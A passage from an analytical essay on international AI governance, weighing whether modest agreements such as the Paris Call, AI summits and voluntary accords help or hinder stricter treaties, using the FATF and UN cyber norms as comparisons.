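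The FATF grew because a country that stayed out or failed its assessment could lose money. The Paris Call has no similar penalty. The FATF has become broader without becoming much more intrusive. After 37 years, it still leaves bank inspections to national governments. Its record suggests that a modest AI body could gain many members, but gives little evidence about whether they would later let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

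Another argument for small steps is that some would be useful whatever comes later. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three regimes: stopping the spread of dangerous AI, verifying limits on it, and giving one international body a monopoly. They conclude that it is too early to tell which is most feasible, but that several policies would be valuable under all three. Even supporters of demanding agreements plan to begin gradually. MIRI's draft includes stages leading from present conditions to the full agreement, and the AI Futures Project has published a list of smaller policies to adopt soon.

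The AI summits offer mixed evidence of step-by-step progress. The meetings, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, helped produce national AI safety institutes, which formed an international network in 2024. The Paris Call's signatories intend to build on that network's work. But Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, points out that companies made specific promises about testing at the first two summits, whereas the Paris declaration of 2025 had only vague goals. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the organisers had by then replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and by "action" they largely meant adopting AI. The American safety institute has since turned towards national security and competition, according to the Prothom Alo column.

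Sceptics can point to longer delays at the United Nations. Government experts on cyber security first met there in 2004 and agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next group deadlocked. Two rival groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and the permanent body that followed is still non-binding. Talks on autonomous weapons grew out of a 2013 UN report, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* discusses a recent setback to a binding treaty on them. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so.

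These cases show that modest agreements can stall, but not that they prevent stronger ones. Showing that would require evidence that governments would have done more without the weaker option. Modest agreements might have this effect, since a president can take credit for a declaration and move on, and a company can tell legislators that its voluntary promises make a law unnecessary. Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* complains that officials keep producing principles while few people build the institutions to carry them out. The Trump administration announced a voluntary accord just after rejecting international control, but the accord can't have caused its opposition, because its vice-president had already attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in Paris in February 2025.

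Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for going directly to a ban, because testing models before release and controlling exports fall far short of the danger. That shortfall is not by itself a reason to reject the smaller measures. Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 10 per cent chance each year of reaching a demanding agreement, or 41 per cent over five years. If a modest step raised the yearly chance to 15 per cent, the five-year chance would be 56 per cent. If it lowered the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the five-year chance would be 23 per cent. Someone who thought the two effects equally likely would expect about 39 per cent, almost the same as with no modest step. The case for the step would then depend on how much it did to prevent accidents. Good evidence that declarations replace treaties would call for different numbers.

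Some steps would also do more than others to prepare for a strict agreement. A registry of chips, a legal duty to report AI incidents, or a sensor that American and Chinese engineers had tested together would save time if leaders later wanted one, but another statement that AI should be trustworthy would not. MIRI warns that delay could make a strict agreement harder to verify, because chips may spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development while governments negotiate. Sheehan, who treats binding agreements as a bonus, accepts that his approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. They could adapt much faster if engineers had already built and tested the necessary equipment.
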